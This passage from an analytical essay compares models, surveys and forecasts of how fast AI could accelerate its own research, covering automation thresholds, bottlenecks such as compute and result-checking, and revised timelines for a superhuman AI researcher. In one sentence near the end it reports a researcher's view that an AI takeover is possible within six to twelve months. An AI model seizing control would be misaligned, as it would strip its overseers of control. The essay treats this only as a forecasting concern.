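They conclude that a software explosion has about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. They think a thirtyfold speedup over a whole year would require a major change in how AI works.

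The feedback loop contributes little to these one-year figures. Since half of past progress came from software, fitting three years of total progress into one requires software to advance six times faster than before, and fitting in ten years requires it to advance 20 times faster. If the initial speedup stayed constant all year, the range from 2 to 32, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, would give a 60% chance of exceeding 6 and a 17% chance of exceeding 20. The full simulation gives 57% and 18%. The headline figures therefore depend mostly on the initial guess about how much a lack of chips would hold back 900 times the labour.

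The feedback loop matters more for short bursts. With it, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 40% chance of fitting three years of AI progress into four months, and about a 10% chance of fitting in ten years. If the pace were constant, those chances would be 21% and zero.

Those faster outcomes also depend more on their assumption that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is exactly 1. If 900 times the labour makes research 8 times faster, their formula implies that a further thousandfold increase in labour makes it 8 times faster again. With ρ = −0.2 and equal weights, the first increase would make research 10 times faster, slightly more than their median, but the second would make it only 2.3 times faster again.

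They also assume that nobody stops to understand what the AI systems are doing, check that they are safe or assess the legal risk. They fairly describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

### A threshold of 15% per point

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough today. Their condition for acceleration multiplies r by how strongly research effort responds to AI capabilities and by how strongly capabilities respond to algorithmic efficiency. They can estimate r and the response of capabilities to efficiency, and then work out how strongly research effort would have to respond to meet the condition.

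To calculate r, they assume algorithmic efficiency triples every year. The research staff and experiment compute of leading companies also roughly triple each year, so r = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.

For the third factor, they measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across past models, each doubling of training compute has been associated with a rise of about 4.5 points. On the logarithmic scale used for elasticities, that is about 6.5 points per unit increase in the natural log of compute. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by the same amount.

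The condition is then 1 × 6.5 × (rise in research effort per point) > 1. Each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

To estimate the actual rise, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent. The two models are 16 points apart. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster, but Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that gain is ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9% per point. The staff would have had to report a nearly twelvefold gain to reach the threshold.

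The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes people's productivity, which is only one part of research effort. Both problems make the loop look stronger than it is. But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If the last eight points had brought a 3.5-fold gain and the first eight almost none, the recent figure would be about 16% per point, just over the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

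The verdict also depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. The threefold estimate covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates tenfold a year, counting later training and everything else developers do to improve a model. The table shows the threshold under different growth rates, with the response of capabilities kept at 6.5. The fivefold rate for research effort is invented.

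| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | r | Threshold per point | Is 9% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | No |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.1 | 13% | No |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% | Yes |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 0.7 | 23% | No |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 1.4 | 11% | No |

Replacing 3 with 10 in one cell reverses the conclusion. Faster growth in research effort, which is plausible, can reverse it again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out because they don't know what share of spending it represents.

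The tenfold estimate also fits poorly with a response of 6.5. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and training compute 4.5-fold, the index should rise by about 25 points a year, but Anthropic needed more than a year to gain 16. With a response of about 4.2, the figures would agree and the threshold would be about 11%, above the observed 9%. I therefore lean slightly towards their verdict, but the calibration can't support much confidence either way.

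### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli objects that most growth models treat enough weak researchers as equal to one excellent one. Taken literally, these models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates which research tasks AI can do from how much work it can do on them.

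In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a given number of chips can do on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall research progress, much as in Amdahl's law. With Tadepalli's central estimate of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, an unlimited supply of AI labour would raise research output about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90%. If only capability improves, the company's automated researchers become more versatile but no more numerous, so the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

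Each condition compares a growth rate with that of research staff, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the amount of work AI can do per chip on a fixed set of tasks grows about 2.5-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these two growth factors is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07, barely above the required 1.

The share of research tasks that AI can do is harder to observe. Tadepalli infers it from METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled human needs. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines this trend with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests and finds that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human-only work. If people still had to do 40% of the work, one doubling would reduce that to 16% and a second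 to about 6%. After subtracting the part of the trend that came from more training compute, he gets 3.45 for the capability condition, where the required value is again 1.

He then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress explodes | 49% |
| Efficiency is too slow | 37% |
| Capability is too slow | 7% |
| Both are too slow | 7% |

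The 49% is the share of Tadepalli's simulations in which both conditions hold, and it depends on ranges that he chose to cover the published evidence. He warns that it isn't the probability of an explosion. He has more trust in the comparison between the two conditions, in which efficiency had the lower value in 80% of simulations.

The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens. Measuring all the other inputs exactly would remove only 24%. An explosion happens in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate range from about 9% a year, for improvements that work equally well at every scale, to 3.2-fold a year, based on the falling price of answering graduate-level science questions.

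Tadepalli uses a different model from Cunningham and colleagues, but both need similar missing numbers about the cost of AI. Tadepalli needs the cost of running AI, which determines how many automated researchers a company has, while Cunningham and colleagues need the cost of training a model of a given quality.

Tadepalli acknowledges that he leaves out experiment compute entirely. Adding it makes the efficiency condition much harder to meet. Greenblatt's formula gives labour a weight of 0.55 in research and experiment compute 0.45. If those weights are right and experiment compute grew 3.7-fold a year, like OpenAI's compute spending, past research effort grew faster than staff numbers suggest, so each gain in efficiency took more effort. With compute fixed, efficiency would then have to grow about 6.9-fold a year for progress to accelerate. Tadepalli's central estimate is 2.5-fold and the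 top of his range is about 7.5-fold, so few of his simulations would still explode. If better algorithms also reduced the compute needed for experiments in the same proportion, about 2.9-fold would be enough.

The model is too pessimistic in other ways. In the model, AI never takes over every research task, and research taste better than any human's counts only as greater efficiency. The forecasters who expect the fastest takeoffs rely heavily on both full automation and superhuman research taste.

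### What people said in 2025

Surveys are a check on the models because people can consider bottlenecks that nobody has modeled. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a small pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

The main question was how likely effective compute was to grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought that better methods for improving a model after its main training were the most likely source of such an acceleration, and that faster growth in physical computing power was unlikely.

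This is a demanding question because the two years have to begin by the end of 2026. If progress ran at twice the old rate until the middle of 2028, the remaining six months would have to contain three years' worth of progress at the old rate. A forecaster could expect an intelligence explosion in late 2028 and still give a low answer.

The participants also said how new evidence would change their forecasts. If AI systems beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the medians would be 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The groups would nearly agree, mostly because the superforecasters would change their minds. The participants would change their forecasts little if AI systems beat humans at day-long tasks, since many already expected that by 2027.

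The experts and superforecasters agreed much less about what would follow. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration of AI. The superforecasters cited technical and physical barriers and expected people to intervene, so their doubts concern the wider transformation at least as much as the software loop. The medians are only suggestive, because there were eighteen participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

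Field and colleagues interviewed AI researchers in the same months and let them name the constraints themselves. Compute came up in 11 of the 25 interviews and data in five, though these counts don't measure how severe the researchers thought each bottleneck was. Some who mentioned compute saw it as an engineering problem that companies would solve by building more, while others saw it as a physical limit that could prevent explosive growth.

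Fifteen of the researchers distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder for AI. Two argued that AI systems can produce plenty of ideas, and that the hard part is telling the few good ones from the rest. Similarly, a scientist at a leading AI company said that once a model can rank its own answers, the need for human time "will drop out".

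Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. The companies' researchers have seen more of the recent progress, but people who believe in fast progress are also more likely to join those companies. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the counts don't represent the field.

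### Forecasts since November 2026

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast several times in a year. At the end of 2025, its new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizon was doubling faster than they had thought.

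The model's forecast depended heavily on how that trend would continue. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one parameter, which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The model had 33 parameters, while METR's alternative has eight. In its August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the team switched to a different starting point, the speedup that AI gives software engineers, because nobody could agree on what time horizon would amount to full automation.

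After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it implied a 1.7-fold speedup of AI progress from AI alone, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that by the end of 2027 AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work.

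Lifland and colleagues get July or September 2027 by extending the recent improvement in research taste, and mid-2028 by extending the speedups that staff report. They also filtered the full model's runs, keeping only those that matched the 1.7-fold speedup. The median date in those runs is February 2027, but it is later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026.

Keeping only the matching runs is a reasonable way to use new evidence, but it relies heavily on runs the team had considered very unlikely. In the typical matching run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The models scored near chance on *TASTE*, which makes that level of taste doubtful for choosing research directions, though it is more plausible for choosing the next experiment. If the speedup instead came partly from more chips, the team kept the wrong runs.

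Tadepalli makes this objection about chips in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). He had earlier estimated that AI labour accounts for 44% of Anthropic's acceleration. That would make the AI-driven speedup about 1.4-fold instead of 1.7-fold, and much less surprising.

He also objects to the step from AI research to other fields. The AI Futures Project treats expert-level ability in all fields as another milestone on the same path. Many people who expect slow progress dispute this, because AI would need data from fields where data is hard to collect. METR studied AI research at one company, so its findings shouldn't change their minds about medicine or management. This objection seems right, and it is a good reason to trust the forecast for an AI researcher more than the forecast for AI that surpasses experts in every field.

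Other forecasters have moved in the same direction, though not always as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. The general press has covered the change too. According to the headline of Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, experts expect superintelligence perhaps as soon as next year.

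Many of these revisions respond to the same heavily redacted report, so they are not independent evidence. Mowshowitz suspects some forecasters are catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed. If a later measurement showed that Anthropic had simply given its researchers many more chips, several of these forecasts would probably move back at the same time.

### Why checking and physical work are missing

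Checking and physical experiments are missing from these models partly because nobody has the data. Outsiders can estimate a company's chips, staff and benchmark scores for each year, but not the hours its researchers spend checking whether results are real.

Modellers can also argue that their estimates of r already include checking, because they come from decades in which researchers had to check their work. A separate term would count that effort twice. This argument fails if checking speeds up less than everything else, as it would if AI produced ideas and code far more quickly but still had to wait for long experiments or human judgement.

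The resulting error is largest in the fastest forecasts. If checking takes a tenth of the time in a research project and AI doesn't speed it up, a predicted twofold speedup of the other work would make the whole project 1.8 times as fast, an eightfold speedup 4.7 times and a 32-fold speedup 7.8 times. The same correction would barely change the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speedup, but it would cut the median by nearly half and the top by three-quarters. The full correction could be too large, because the researchers whose guesses went into that range may already have allowed for some of this effect.

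Forecasts that extend current trends are also likely to miss the bottleneck of slow checking, because a fixed delay has little visible effect while AI only doubles the pace of research.

Leaving physical processes out of a model of the software loop does little harm. But if someone used the same model to predict when the wider transformation will happen, new drugs, factories and robots would seem to arrive almost as soon as AI could design them.

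Other omissions make the forecasts predict progress that is too slow. Davidson and Houlden, Tadepalli, and the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues all hold computing power fixed, while companies keep adding chips. Most of the models also leave out the money that better AI brings in. These omissions could outweigh slow checking in the first year or two of a software explosion. But the delays they leave out probably matter more for a tenfold speedup that lasts several years, or for anything that has to be built, so those forecasts are more likely to be too fast.
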